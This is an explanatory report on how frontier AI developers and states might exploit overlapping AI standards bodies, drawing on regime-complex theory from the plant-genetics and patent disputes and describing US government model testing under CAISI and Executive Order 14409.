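# How frontier AI developers and states exploit overlapping standards bodies

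## The bodies that write AI safety norms and what each can enforce

AI safety norms are the rules, standards and test methods meant to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. The strictest of them concern frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Standards committees, government laboratories, international organisations, legislatures and industry groups write these norms. Political scientists use the term "regime complex" for a set of partly overlapping institutions that govern one subject with no agreed hierarchy. A venue is any body or process in which someone can write a norm, test against it or enforce it. A government or company that faces several venues can pick the most favourable one, create another, or write a rule in one that conflicts with a rule elsewhere. What it gains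 depends on what each venue produces and what happens to a developer that ignores it.

### Standards, evaluations and alignment requirements

A standard is an agreed way of doing something. *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) distinguishes technical standards, which specify details such as interfaces, data formats and test procedures, from management standards, which prescribe how an organisation runs its processes. A company can be certified under a management standard and still sell a model that behaves badly, because the certificate covers the company's procedures, not the model's performance.

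The formal definition, which Croatia's national standards body HZN reproduces, is narrower. It requires a recognised body to approve the document by consensus, so a company's own safety policy does not qualify. A single firm's design can still become the standard in practice. Mueller and Yoo give the example of CUDA, Nvidia's computing platform, which was for a time almost indispensable for training advanced models. They also distinguish standards from the many lists of AI principles, whose commitments to fairness or transparency give engineers little guidance on what to build.

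Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade, compliance with a standard is voluntary, while compliance with a technical regulation is mandatory (American National Standards Institute [ANSI], 2022).

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Testers choose tasks, such as breaking into a simulated computer network, and decide which tools and how many attempts the model gets. They then run the model and score the results against a threshold, a human or an earlier model. Each of these choices can change the outcome. A model that fails on a single attempt without tools may succeed with a hundred attempts and a command line, so whoever writes the test method has considerable influence over which models look dangerous. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation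 based in Beijing, distinguishes safety evaluation, which assesses a system's capabilities, vulnerabilities and possible effects, from red teaming, in which dedicated people look for weaknesses and ways to misuse the system.

An alignment requirement obliges a developer to test for, prevent or report cases where a model acts against its developer's or user's intent, such as by deceiving them or evading their control. One example is a duty to check whether a model behaves differently when it detects a test. A ban on releasing a model that helps users make chemical weapons is not an alignment requirement, because such a model does what its user wants. The World Internet Conference report lists deception and loss of control among catastrophic and existential risks, but describes the conditions that could trigger such risks as insufficiently understood, which leaves a committee little basis for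 setting a pass mark.

### How a voluntary norm becomes binding

No standards body can fine a company for ignoring its standard. Enforcement has to come from elsewhere, most directly from a statute. Coglianese (2022) notes that lawmakers can make a voluntary code legally binding by incorporating it by reference, which means that a law names the code and makes its contents part of the law.

American states have mostly preferred weaker links between their AI laws and outside standards. *Incentives or Obligations?*, Fryc's analysis for the Future of Privacy Forum, compares five states. Texas gives companies an affirmative defence, which defeats a claim if the company proves it, for complying with the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, or with a comparable framework. California requires frontier developers to disclose whether and how far they incorporate national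 standards, international standards and industry best practice, and New York's law is similar. Montana requires those who deploy AI in critical infrastructure to have a risk management framework that considers external standards. Colorado's original act went furthest by both imposing a mandate on deployers and offering a defence, but a state working group later proposed deleting the references to outside standards. The same NIST framework can therefore give a company a defence in Texas and be something a developer has to report on in California. On Fryc's reading, a developer that incorporates very little can meet California's duty by disclosing that.

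Under European law's presumption of conformity, anyone who follows a recognised standard counts as complying with the law unless someone shows otherwise. The EU's AI Act extends this presumption to general-purpose models as well as high-risk systems, but only for the requirements that the standard covers (quoted in Hurwitz and Lu, 2026, *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*). A developer may ignore the standard, but must then demonstrate compliance by its own means.

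Private parties can also enforce standards. Hurwitz and Lu observe that contracts, insurance and procurement can make a voluntary standard effectively mandatory. If a government department or a bank requires a certificate in its purchasing terms, a supplier without one loses the sale. A supplier that signs the contract and then stops following the standard is in breach. This works only on developers that want the customer's business, and only while the customer keeps the requirement.

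Finally, standards can matter in lawsuits. When somebody sues over harm, a judge or jury asks whether the company took reasonable care, and a published standard is evidence of what reasonable care looks like. Commentators disagree about how much weight courts give that evidence. Fryc argues that frameworks such as NIST's are becoming de facto legal requirements and that following them can settle most strict-liability cases, in which the injured person need not prove carelessness. Hurwitz and Lu surveyed reported court decisions on technology and found that following a standard is almost never conclusive, and that departing from one is rarely enough on its own to lose a case. They acknowledge that their sample is fairly small, but Fryc relies on selected rulings rather than a survey, and some of those rulings undercut the argument. In one, a manufacturer had met industry standards while resisting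 safer designs because of their cost. Hurwitz and Lu also expect AI standards to count for less than older ones, because AI standards were written before there was much experience of accidents. A developer that chooses a lenient standard in the hope of immunity from lawsuits probably won't get it unless legislation grants it.

Where no standard exists, companies interpret the law themselves. Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* argues that a provider certifying its own system against a vague statute defines in its internal documentation what the statute means in practice, and that the first courts to hear a case are likely to refer back to that definition. This is a forecast, and the article cites no ruling under the AI Act to support it. If the forecast is right, a developer can benefit from a standards committee's delays without attending its meetings.

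### How ISO and IEC write a standard

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run a joint committee on information technology, JTC 1, whose subcommittee SC 42 handles AI. Its members are national standards bodies, one per country. According to its *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025), 49 were participating members, which must vote, and 26 were observers as of September 2025. The subcommittee had published 40 documents and had 61 projects under way, including a series on testing AI systems and a project on reporting AI incidents.

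Under the ISO/IEC directives (2026), a national body or another eligible proposer submits a new work item. Two-thirds of the participating members voting must approve it, and in a committee of SC 42's size, at least five participating members must also nominate experts. Those experts draft the text in a working group, where they act in a personal capacity. The full committee then comments on the draft until its chair judges that consensus exists. The directives define consensus as the absence of sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. They do not require unanimity or treat sustained opposition as a veto.

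Formal votes follow. National bodies have twelve weeks to vote on the enquiry draft and, if the committee makes technical changes afterwards, six weeks on the final one. Each ballot has to pass two tests:

- at least two-thirds of the votes cast by participating members are in favour;
- no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against.

Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments do not count. As ISO points out, the second test includes votes from countries that had no part in developing the standard. It is also easier to fail than the first. If only SC 42's 49 participating members voted, 13 objections would defeat a draft that the other 36 supported.

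The default comment and voting periods alone add up to 38 weeks, though a committee can skip some stages. ISO and IEC automatically cancel a project that has not reached the final ballot within 36 months, though the deadline can be extended once by up to a year. By comparison, frontier developers release new models several times a year. In the subcommittee's 2025 road map, one working group listed a "potential AGI related topic" (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence) under the heading of five years and more.

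Companies cannot vote at ISO, but their employees can join a working group as a national body's experts. Liaison organisations must be non-profit, so a company cannot become one, but an association of companies can. Category A liaisons, the highest class, may comment, appoint experts and propose new work. ISO lists MLCommons, a consortium that builds AI benchmarks, in that category, along with the OECD, the European Commission and the UN's telecommunications agency.

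Governments can also work inside and outside SC 42 at the same time. SESEC's *SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting* (2025), a report from Europe's seconded standards expert in China, reported that more than 100 of the committee's slightly more than 800 registered experts were Chinese. China was also planning 344 national AI standards at the time.

### The other venues

Europe's standards bodies CEN and CENELEC also work through national members, but the standards they write are meant to support a law. The European Commission said in reply to an inquiry that it sends the bodies a request, reviews what they produce and, if satisfied, cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. EU law calls a standard written at the Commission's request a harmonised standard. Once it is cited, anything that meets the standard has a presumption of conformity with the legal requirements the standard covers.

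The committees have no enforcement power of their own, but when they missed their August 2025 deadline for the AI Act, the Commission responded by proposing to postpone parts of the Act. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced an exceptional measure that lets an AI standard skip its formal vote after a positive enquiry. Their quality-management standard for the Act, EN 18286, went from enquiry to adoption in under a year, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its application as a harmonised standard to 14 October 2026. Six weeks later the European Ombudsman, the EU's maladministration watchdog, asked the Commission to be more open about how such standards are developed (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

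National institutes are government bodies that test advanced models, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Commerce Department's testing centre, formerly the US AI Safety Institute. They produce test results, tools and guidance, and they can keep up with model releases because they don't need other countries to agree. Several belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which compares methods but has no power over its members.

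The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy market democracies, issues AI principles and collects voluntary reports from companies. The UN General Assembly gives every state one vote and passes resolutions that do not bind companies. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, writes technical recommendations and lets companies take part in the drafting alongside governments.

Only legislatures can punish a developer that never agreed to the rule, but they are also slow. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the European Commission proposed the Act in 2021, lawmakers amended it in 2026, and it will take full effect only in 2028. Parts of it already apply. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November 2026 that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

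Industry bodies are quicker because only their members have to agree. The Frontier Model Forum, which leading developers support, puts identifying best practices and supporting standards for frontier safety at the top of its mission, as Hurwitz and Lu note. MLCommons publishes benchmarks that anyone may use.

| Venue | Who belongs | Who decides | What comes out | How long it takes | What happens to a developer that ignores it |
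|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 | 49 participating and 26 observing national bodies | National bodies, by vote | International standards and technical reports | Up to 36 months to the final ballot, or 48 with an extension | Nothing directly; possible lost contracts and a weaker position in court |
| CEN and CENELEC | European national standards bodies | National members; the Commission decides on citation | European standards, some harmonised | Missed the August 2025 deadline; EN 18286 took under a year from enquiry to adoption | Loses the presumption of conformity and must prove compliance another way |
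| National institutes | Staff of one government | That government | Evaluations, test tools, guidance | No fixed timetable; can follow model releases | No penalty unless a national law or contract adds one |
| Institute network | National institutes and similar bodies | Members, by agreement | Shared methods, joint tests | No fixed timetable | Nothing |
| OECD | Member governments | Members, by consensus | Principles, company reports | First AI principles in 2019, revision in 2024 | Nothing, though its absence from the published reports is visible |
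| UN General Assembly | All UN member states | States, one vote each | Resolutions, expert panels, dialogues | Yearly sessions | Nothing |
| ITU | Governments, with companies and universities as sector members | Mainly governments | Technical recommendations | Four-year study periods | Nothing unless a national law adopts the text |
| Legislatures | Elected members; in the EU also governments | Majorities | Statutes | EU AI Act: 2021 to 2028 | Fines, orders or lawsuits, depending on the statute |
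| Industry bodies | Companies, sometimes with academics | Members | Benchmarks, best-practice papers | As fast as members agree | At most, loss of membership or reputation |

### Where the venues overlap

Many bodies have a hand in how models are tested for dangerous abilities. In April 2026 Singapore proposed an international standard for testing generative AI, ISO/IEC 42119-8, which Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) calls the first of its kind. MLCommons is helping to write it and says it covers benchmarks, red teaming and safety evaluation. MLCommons also publishes its own benchmarks, which two existing ISO/IEC standards cite as examples. National institutes design and run their own tests, and the AI Act requires evaluations from the developers of the most capable models, who also have in-house methods. The World Internet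 Conference report calls for coordinated evaluations that would produce comparable evidence. Its survey of 24 countries found most of them weaker in technical safety and evaluation than in institutions and organisation.

Within a jurisdiction, a statute prevails over a standard. The closest equivalent across jurisdictions is the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, which requires governments to base technical regulations on relevant international standards where these exist and would work. The agreement covers trade in goods and binds governments, not developers. Liaison arrangements at SC 42 let the OECD, the ITU and the Commission read and comment on drafts, but don't give them a vote or oblige them to adopt the resulting standards. If an ISO method, a national institute's test and an industry benchmark give different results for the same model, the three bodies have no shared rule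 for deciding which result counts.

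## Forum shopping, regime shifting and strategic inconsistency

Political scientists learned how governments respond to overlapping, unranked rules largely by studying two disputes, one over who owns plant genes and one over how far patents should reach. *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (Raustiala and Victor, 2004) introduced the term "regime complex" to describe the rules on plant genes.

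### Five agreements on plant genes

For most of history anyone could take a seed or a cutting from another country and breed from it, which lawyers later called "common heritage". By the end of the 1990s states claimed the wild plants on their territory, and companies could own the varieties and drugs derived from those plants. Raustiala and Victor attribute the change to money. Biologists learned to recombine DNA in the 1970s, the US Supreme Court allowed a patent on genetically engineered bacteria in 1980, and American companies then wanted similar protection abroad. Developing countries, where many of the useful wild plants grow, complained that they gave away the raw material and then had to pay for the products.

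Five sets of international rules covered the subject, and each had its own constituency.

| Agreement or body | Who dominated it | What it provided |
|---|---|---|
| UPOV convention on plant varieties (1961) | Plant breeders | Breeders' rights over new varieties |
| Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), Undertaking of 1983 and a later treaty | Agriculture ministries | Common heritage at first, national sovereignty from 1991 |
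| CGIAR, a network of crop research centres | Crop researchers | Open access to seed collections |
| Convention on Biological Diversity (1992) | Environment ministries | National sovereignty over wild plants and a share of the benefits from their use |
| TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's (WTO) agreement on intellectual property (1994) | Trade negotiators and patent lawyers | Patents or some equivalent protection for plant varieties |

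Mostly the same governments belonged to the biodiversity convention and the WTO, but they sent different ministries with different aims. None of these agreements outranked the others. International lawyers have doctrines for such conflicts, such as the rule that a later treaty prevails over an earlier one, but Raustiala and Victor found them too vague to settle much.

They put forward four conjectures about how rules develop in such a setting:

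- existing agreements limit what negotiators can write into new ones (path dependence);
- governments look for the venue that suits them best (forum shopping);
- rules written in different places come to contradict one another;
- negotiators leave the contradictions in place and work them out during implementation.

The drafting of TRIPS illustrates path dependence. When negotiators reached the subject of plants in the late 1980s, breeders' rights had been in national and international law for decades, and opponents of ownership could cite the FAO's 1983 text. Because neither side could start afresh, the negotiators let each country choose between patents and an effective system of its own, and scheduled a review for 1998, which had barely begun by the end of 2003. Raustiala and Victor contrast this with the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, whose negotiators had no earlier rules on the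 chemicals to work around and agreed on precise limits and timetables. Path dependence shaped individual clauses of the plant rules, but it did not prevent the system as a whole from moving from free access to ownership within a few decades.

The evidence for forum shopping is simpler. Developing countries took their demands for redistribution to the FAO because it was open to every state and they dominated it. The United States preferred the trade talks, where it could offer access to its market in exchange for stronger patent rules.

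Deadlines also mattered. The biodiversity convention had to be ready for the 1992 Rio summit, and TRIPS was part of a trade round that no government wanted to delay over seeds. Both negotiations produced texts that were vague or clashed with other agreements. The FAO's specialised talks had no such deadline and could pause until the main parties agreed.

CGIAR's seed collections show how a contradiction can be settled in practice. The parties tried the easiest fixes first and negotiated a new treaty only when those failed. The collections' managers shared samples with everyone, which conflicted with the biodiversity convention's new rule that countries control access to their own plants. At first the managers ignored the rule, or tried to separate seeds collected before 1992 from those collected afterwards. Separating them was expensive and almost unworkable, because a modern crop variety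 descends from dozens of strains of different origins and dates. About a decade later, an FAO treaty put 35 food crops and 29 feed crops into a common pool. Anyone who sells a product bred from the pool has to pay part of the profit into a conservation fund.

### Contradictions on purpose

Some of the contradictions were deliberate. In what Raustiala and Victor call strategic inconsistency, states write a rule in one agreement that contradicts a rule in another, so that lawyers and diplomats feel obliged to reconcile the two.

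Their main examples are the FAO Undertaking and the biodiversity convention. In 1983 a coalition of mostly Latin American countries put the Undertaking on the FAO's agenda. The Undertaking treated all plant genetic material as common heritage, including the improved varieties that breeders regarded as their property. TRIPS did not yet exist, so the immediate target was the UPOV convention. The biodiversity convention came when the TRIPS text was nearly finished. Developing countries secured language in it that could be read as placing patents below environmental protection and development. They also secured a duty to share the benefits of genetic resources "in a fair and equitable way". The United States strongly opposed that duty and never ratified the convention.

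The results were modest. Eight industrialised countries entered formal reservations to the Undertaking. A 1989 annex obscured the disagreement without resolving it, and in 1991 the developing countries themselves abandoned the common heritage principle because they preferred to own their plants rather than share them. Raustiala and Victor describe the 1983 text as largely a symbolic victory and conclude that neither the FAO nor the biodiversity convention did much to change how genetic material moved. However, the contradictions did determine the subject of diplomatic negotiations for the next decade. The evidence that states created them deliberately is also weaker than the term "strategic" suggests, since Raustiala and Victor infer intent from who sponsored the texts and what they contain, not from negotiators' accounts of their plans.

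States that favor an existing rule can respond to a new agreement by seeking a savings clause, a provision that the new agreement leaves rights and duties under older ones unchanged. When governments negotiated a protocol on trade in genetically modified organisms in the late 1990s, much of the bargaining concerned a savings clause to protect WTO rules. Lawyers still disagree about whether such clauses work. In *Regime Proliferation and World Politics*, Drezner (2007) described how the dispute continued, with the United States insisting on the WTO's demand for scientific proof of harm and the European Union relying on the protocol's precautionary principle. Neither side could show that its agreement took precedence.

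### Patents: into the WTO and out again

The United States and its allies had themselves changed venues to get TRIPS. In the late 1970s American companies began pressing for stronger patent protection in developing countries. They went first to the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the responsible UN agency, where each country has one vote. Developing countries were the majority there and wanted to lower the minimum standards. According to *Contested multilateralism* (Morse and Keohane, 2014), the developed countries concluded that WIPO would never give them what they wanted and took the matter to the trade talks that later created the WTO.

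Developing countries argued that intellectual property belonged at WIPO, but they agreed to discuss it in the trade round because they believed the talks would deal mainly with counterfeit goods. The United States widened the agenda, partly by threatening trade sanctions. By the end, developing countries had to accept a nearly finished text or lose the tariff cuts that came with it. The resulting agreement, TRIPS, set minimum standards for every WTO member and let governments enforce them through the WTO's dispute procedure, which can end in trade retaliation. WIPO's members soon passed resolutions requiring the agency to help countries comply with TRIPS. WIPO recovered some of its standing after the WTO's own negotiations stalled.

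The losing side, developing countries and sympathetic campaign groups, then took intellectual property into bodies dealing with biodiversity, plant genetic resources, public health and human rights. Laurence Helfer, the legal scholar who developed the idea of regime shifting, traced this move. These bodies had mandates closer to what developing countries wanted, and their officials were more inclined to see a patent as an obstacle to medicine. *The Politics of International Regime Complexity* (Alter and Meunier, 2009) describes how developing countries encouraged the World Health Organization (WHO), among others, to pronounce on the balance between patents and public health. They then cited those pronouncements at the WTO and negotiated to have exceptions written into the trade rules. At Doha in 2001 the WTO's members declared that TRIPS should not prevent governments from protecting public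 health. They clarified the declaration in 2003 and agreed a permanent amendment in 2005.

Helfer distinguishes forum shopping from regime shifting by the actor's aim. A forum shopper wants a favourable decision on a particular problem and leaves the rules as they are. Alter and Meunier cite governments that picked the election monitors they thought most likely to approve their elections, which is close to what a developer does when it chooses who will test its model. A regime shifter wants to change the rules, and may spend years collecting statements in one venue to use in another. Forum shopping and strategic inconsistency can both be steps in such a campaign. A single choice of venue therefore rarely shows whether an actor is forum shopping or regime shifting, and one has to look at what the actor does with the result.

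Founding a new body serves the same purpose as moving to an existing one. Morse and Keohane call the first "competitive regime creation" and reserve "regime shifting" for moves between existing institutions. The main difference is that a founder has to recruit members but can write the voting rules.

Alter and Meunier also describe strategic inconsistency a little differently from Raustiala and Victor. In their version, a state creates a conflicting rule to gain more latitude in choosing which rule to obey, rather than to get the other rule changed, as in the original version. A government that only wants this latitude has no reason to press for a settlement and may do best if the conflict lasts.

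### The argument over who gains

Drezner argues that having many venues favours powerful states. A single clear set of rules restrains them because everybody can see when they break it. That restraint weakens as institutions multiply, because a state accused of breaking one agreement can reply that it is following another. When two rules have equal legal standing, the side that can punish the other has the better bargaining position. Antigua and Barbuda, for example, won a WTO case against the American ban on offshore internet gambling but had little means of enforcing the ruling. Powerful states also have the resources to create new institutions and the lawyers to keep track of all of them. Small states can shop for forums too, but Drezner argues that they gain less from it than they lose when others do the same.

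Drezner chose the Doha declaration as a hard test because the weaker side had apparently won there. He argues that the United States had unusual reasons to give way in November 2001. An attempt to launch a trade round had collapsed in Seattle two years before, the September 11 attacks had just happened, and Washington badly wanted a success. A former American trade official told Drezner that the chief negotiator, Robert Zoellick, had calculated that conceding on medicines would help secure one. Once the pressure had passed, the United States put patent rules stricter than TRIPS into its bilateral trade agreements. The most common of these, in its American version, stops makers of generic drugs from relying on the original manufacturer's test data for five years. All the American agreements Drezner examined from 2000 onwards had such provisions. He concedes that this was a second-best outcome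 for Washington, which would have preferred no declaration at all.

Benvenisti and Downs (2007) argue in *The Empire's New Clothes* that international law is fragmented partly by accident and partly because powerful states are trying to keep their dominance. Narrow agreements on single subjects stop weak states from trading a concession on one issue for a gain on another. Blurred boundaries between agreements make it hard for courts and other bodies to put the system back in order. Because nobody appears to have designed the result, no government has to answer for it. Benvenisti and Downs list strategies that include negotiating in one-off or rarely convened settings, keeping treaty bodies' authority narrow, and leaving a regime or threatening to.

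Helfer's research supports a more hopeful view of what weak states can do. Alter and Meunier read it as a case of international rules adjusting to the interests of developing countries. The obligations in TRIPS did not change fundamentally, but developing countries secured more flexibility than American and European patent holders wanted and resisted some of the pressure for stricter bilateral deals. Drezner's account of the same years appears to conflict with this because he surveyed signed trade agreements, which show what the signatories accepted but leave out countries that refused to sign.

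Alter and Meunier don't take a side. The studies they brought together point in both directions, and they report a suggestion by one contributor, Christina Davis, that real opportunities to shop between forums may be rarer than scholars suppose. They also expect overlap to matter little where governments agree, since those governments will tidy up the rules. Some changes in their cases were unplanned side effects. Regional trade deals, for example, reduced support for the WTO's talks by settling the easy issues elsewhere.

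Morse and Keohane model when a dissatisfied group will act at all after failing to change an institution from within. If the group has nowhere else to go, the institution stays as it is. If the group can credibly threaten to leave and nobody inside can block reform, the institution changes and no rival appears. A split becomes likely when the institution doubts the threat or when a member or official vetoes the change. Counting visible moves between venues therefore misses the most effective threats, because they bring about reform without a move.

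In their cases, the strongest states don't always get their way. Germany, with Danish and Spanish support, led the founding of a renewable energy agency in 2009 over American resistance, because it thought the existing International Energy Agency (IEA) was too attached to fossil fuels. By January 2013 the United States had signed up, and the IEA had become more positive about renewables. European countries and campaign groups negotiated bans on landmines and cluster munitions outside the established weapons convention, against the opposition of the United States, China and Russia. Most of the challengers were nevertheless rich, and in global health they included donors and private foundations. After the WHO closed a vaccine programme in 1999, the Gates Foundation helped to launch the vaccine alliance GAVI outside the organisation, and the WHO became a partner in a field it used to run.

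In 2008 the European Court of Justice put pressure on the UN Security Council when it struck down the EU regulation that froze the assets of Yassin Kadi, whom the Council had put on its terrorism sanctions list. The court found that Kadi had had no proper chance to contest the listing. European governments could not enforce sanctions that their own courts had annulled, which gave the Council a practical reason to respond. In 2009 it created an ombudsperson to hear such complaints. In 2011 it strengthened the office, so that a recommendation to remove a name stood unless the sanctions committee agreed unanimously to reject it. By 2013 the process had removed 26 people from the list and refused to remove three.

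Conflict between institutions may even leave everybody better off in the end. *Contested multilateralism as credible signaling* treats such conflict as a reaction to deadlock. Setting up a rival institution or a contradictory rule requires a sacrifice, so a group that does it shows that its dissatisfaction is genuine. The short-run loss can then lead to an accommodation between the institutions. On this view, a clash that ends in a joint rule is a success, even if the rule is some way from what either side wanted.

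### What would count as evidence

Drezner and Helfer differ partly in their baselines. Drezner compares many venues with one well-defined regime. The developing countries in Helfer's account already had such a regime, TRIPS, but it worked against them, so a second venue gave them bargaining power. Both could be right, because overlap may help the strong in general and still be the best tool available to the weak.

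An enforceable rule close to what the powerful state first asked for would support Drezner's argument if it followed a change of venue that opponents could not match or reverse. The move from WIPO to the WTO fits this well. So does Hafner-Burton's statistical finding, which Drezner cites, that human rights clauses in American and European trade agreements affected governments' conduct more than UN human rights treaties did. This suggests that rules have more effect when a powerful market backs them.

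Supporting Helfer's position requires evidence of a change in the original venue's text or practice, a documented link between that change and the work done elsewhere, and some sign that the change lasted. Doha clearly meets the first requirement. The link is weaker, because developing countries also had leverage inside the WTO, where they could hold up an entire trade round. A health campaign without that leverage might have achieved much less. Whether the gain lasted depends on when one looks. In 2001 it would have looked like a victory for the weak, but by 2006 the aid organisation Oxfam was complaining that every new American trade deal disregarded the declaration.

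The charge that powerful states fragment the law on purpose is the hardest to test. Benvenisti and Downs say that fragmentation conceals intent, so a lack of incriminating documents counts neither for nor against them. Minutes or instructions showing that a government split up a subject to keep its opponents apart would support their case, while evidence that the split followed the boundaries between ministries would weaken it. De Bièvre and Thomann (2010) provide some evidence of the second kind in *Forum Shopping in the Global Intellectual Property Rights Regime*, where they include the specialisation of government agencies, alongside diverging preferences, among their reasons for forum shopping. An environment ministry goes to the environmental body because it has a seat there, and the resulting rule may contradict the trade ministry's without anyone intending it.

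### Four questions for any case

Contradictory rules are common, then, and strategy is only one of the explanations. To call a contradiction strategic, one needs answers to four questions:

1. Was another venue open to the chooser, either an existing one or one it could realistically found?
2. Did the chooser expect a better result in the venue it picked?
3. Is there a record of intent?
4. Did the clash put pressure on the other venue?

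Voting rules, membership and past decisions usually show what a venue is likely to decide. The likely results at WIPO and the FAO were clear in advance because WIPO gives each country one vote and developing countries hold a majority at the FAO. Evidence of intent has to come from whoever chose the venue, through a public statement, a lobbying submission, a negotiating instruction or an official's later account. Showing that they benefited is not enough, because the benefit may have been accidental. Pressure means that the other venue did something it probably would not have done otherwise, such as reopening a text, granting an exemption or starting talks on alignment.

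An inconsistency that fails both of the last two questions is accidental, not strategic. If there is a record of intent but no pressure, someone tried the strategy and it failed. If there is pressure but no record of intent, the effect is real but the motive is unproven. The conflict over CGIAR's seed collections is an example of this last case. It forced a new treaty, but Raustiala and Victor give no sign that anyone wrote the biodiversity convention in order to change the collections. The move from WIPO to the WTO passes all four parts of the test. The test is cautious, so it will not classify an inconsistency as strategic if the government responsible hides its reasons well.

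Scholars developed this theory for treaties, but most AI norms are voluntary. A state bound by two conflicting treaties has to break one or find a reading that reconciles them, while a developer facing two conflicting voluntary standards can drop one. Contradiction by itself therefore creates much less pressure in AI, and the answer to the fourth question will often depend on whether a statute, a purchasing contract or a regulator has attached consequences to one of the two texts. AI developers can also choose their own certifier or help found a standards body, whereas the American patent holders of the 1980s needed a government to change venue for them.

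Informal rules have changed formal ones before, at least when powerful states backed them. The Financial Action Task Force, which grew out of a G7 summit in 1989, has no treaty, yet its forty recommendations on money laundering won wide compliance. Drezner reports that the large economies got the treaty-based International Monetary Fund to monitor whether countries follow such standards. In 2003 the United States and ten partners set up the Proliferation Security Initiative after a Spanish warship stopped a North Korean vessel carrying missiles but had to release it, because the law of the sea gave no ground for seizing the cargo. The initiative has no formal structure or explicit legal mandate, but its members arranged boarding agreements with countries that register other states' ships. According to Morse and Keohane, this changed how navies intercept cargo without changing the text of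 the law of the sea.

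## Government testing in the United States and the network of national institutes

Since 2023, the US Commerce Department has run an office that tests frontier models, which it has renamed twice. The Biden administration founded the office as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the standards agency NIST, and gave it no legal power over developers. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, leading companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with the office and to follow the administration's guidelines on tests and transparency reports.

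In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), saying that national security had served for too long as a cover for censorship and regulation. The centre kept its testing work, with an emphasis on cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and models from rival countries. Lutnick also told it to defend American technology against foreign regulation that he considered burdensome and unnecessary, and to help ensure American dominance of international AI standards. CAISI belonged to a network of national institutes, so it now had instructions to resist some of the rules that its partners' governments might write.

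For a while the centre's position grew stronger. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, and renegotiated versions of earlier ones. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with weakened safeguards or none, which let testers measure what a model could do as well as what it would refuse. Lutnick had also made the centre industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI.

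Four weeks later President Trump signed an order that gave the cyber benchmark, the most sensitive part of this work, to other agencies. Mahasenan (2026), in *White House Restricts Public AI Safety Reports Amid Security Concerns*, reported on 10 June that the White House had told the centre to stop publishing reports on its evaluations of advanced models.

In the autumn, CAISI took its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The federal government had replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" after a September executive order, which Talking Points Memo's *Trump's Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) discusses. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts find the new term more aspirational than accurate. Because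 the vocabulary changed across the whole government, the new name is weak evidence of any new policy towards the centre.

Control of the centre had started moving to the White House earlier. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information that in about April Lutnick had invited Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, to co-manage the centre. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said the plan was a response to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

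The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that the centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The centre had hired and fired a director within days in April, the replacement had resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST had since doubled as acting director. It had also stopped publishing its assessments, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff, said that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

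Critics told the Associated Press that political appointees might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The critics' fear is hard to check from outside because readers can't compare an original finding with an edited version when neither is public.

### Executive Order 14409

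The order that moved the cyber benchmark is Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Its section on frontier models works as follows:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at advanced cyber operations. They consult White House officials and the Commerce Department, through NIST.
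2. They determine the threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model". The order reserves this determination for the NSA's director, who consults the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others from the Department of War.
3. A developer may approach the government to find out whether a model still under development is covered.
4. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
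5. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

Developers can decline to take part. The order says nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. The 30-day period ends when a model is released to trusted partners, not to the public, so the government's lead over ordinary users may be considerably longer.

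NIST has a say in how the agencies design the benchmark, but the order doesn't name it among those the NSA's director must consult on the determination. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, the order's rejected May draft left the Commerce Secretary out of the consultations altogether. The draft also allowed the government up to 90 days of access, which some industry officials had tried to cut to 14.

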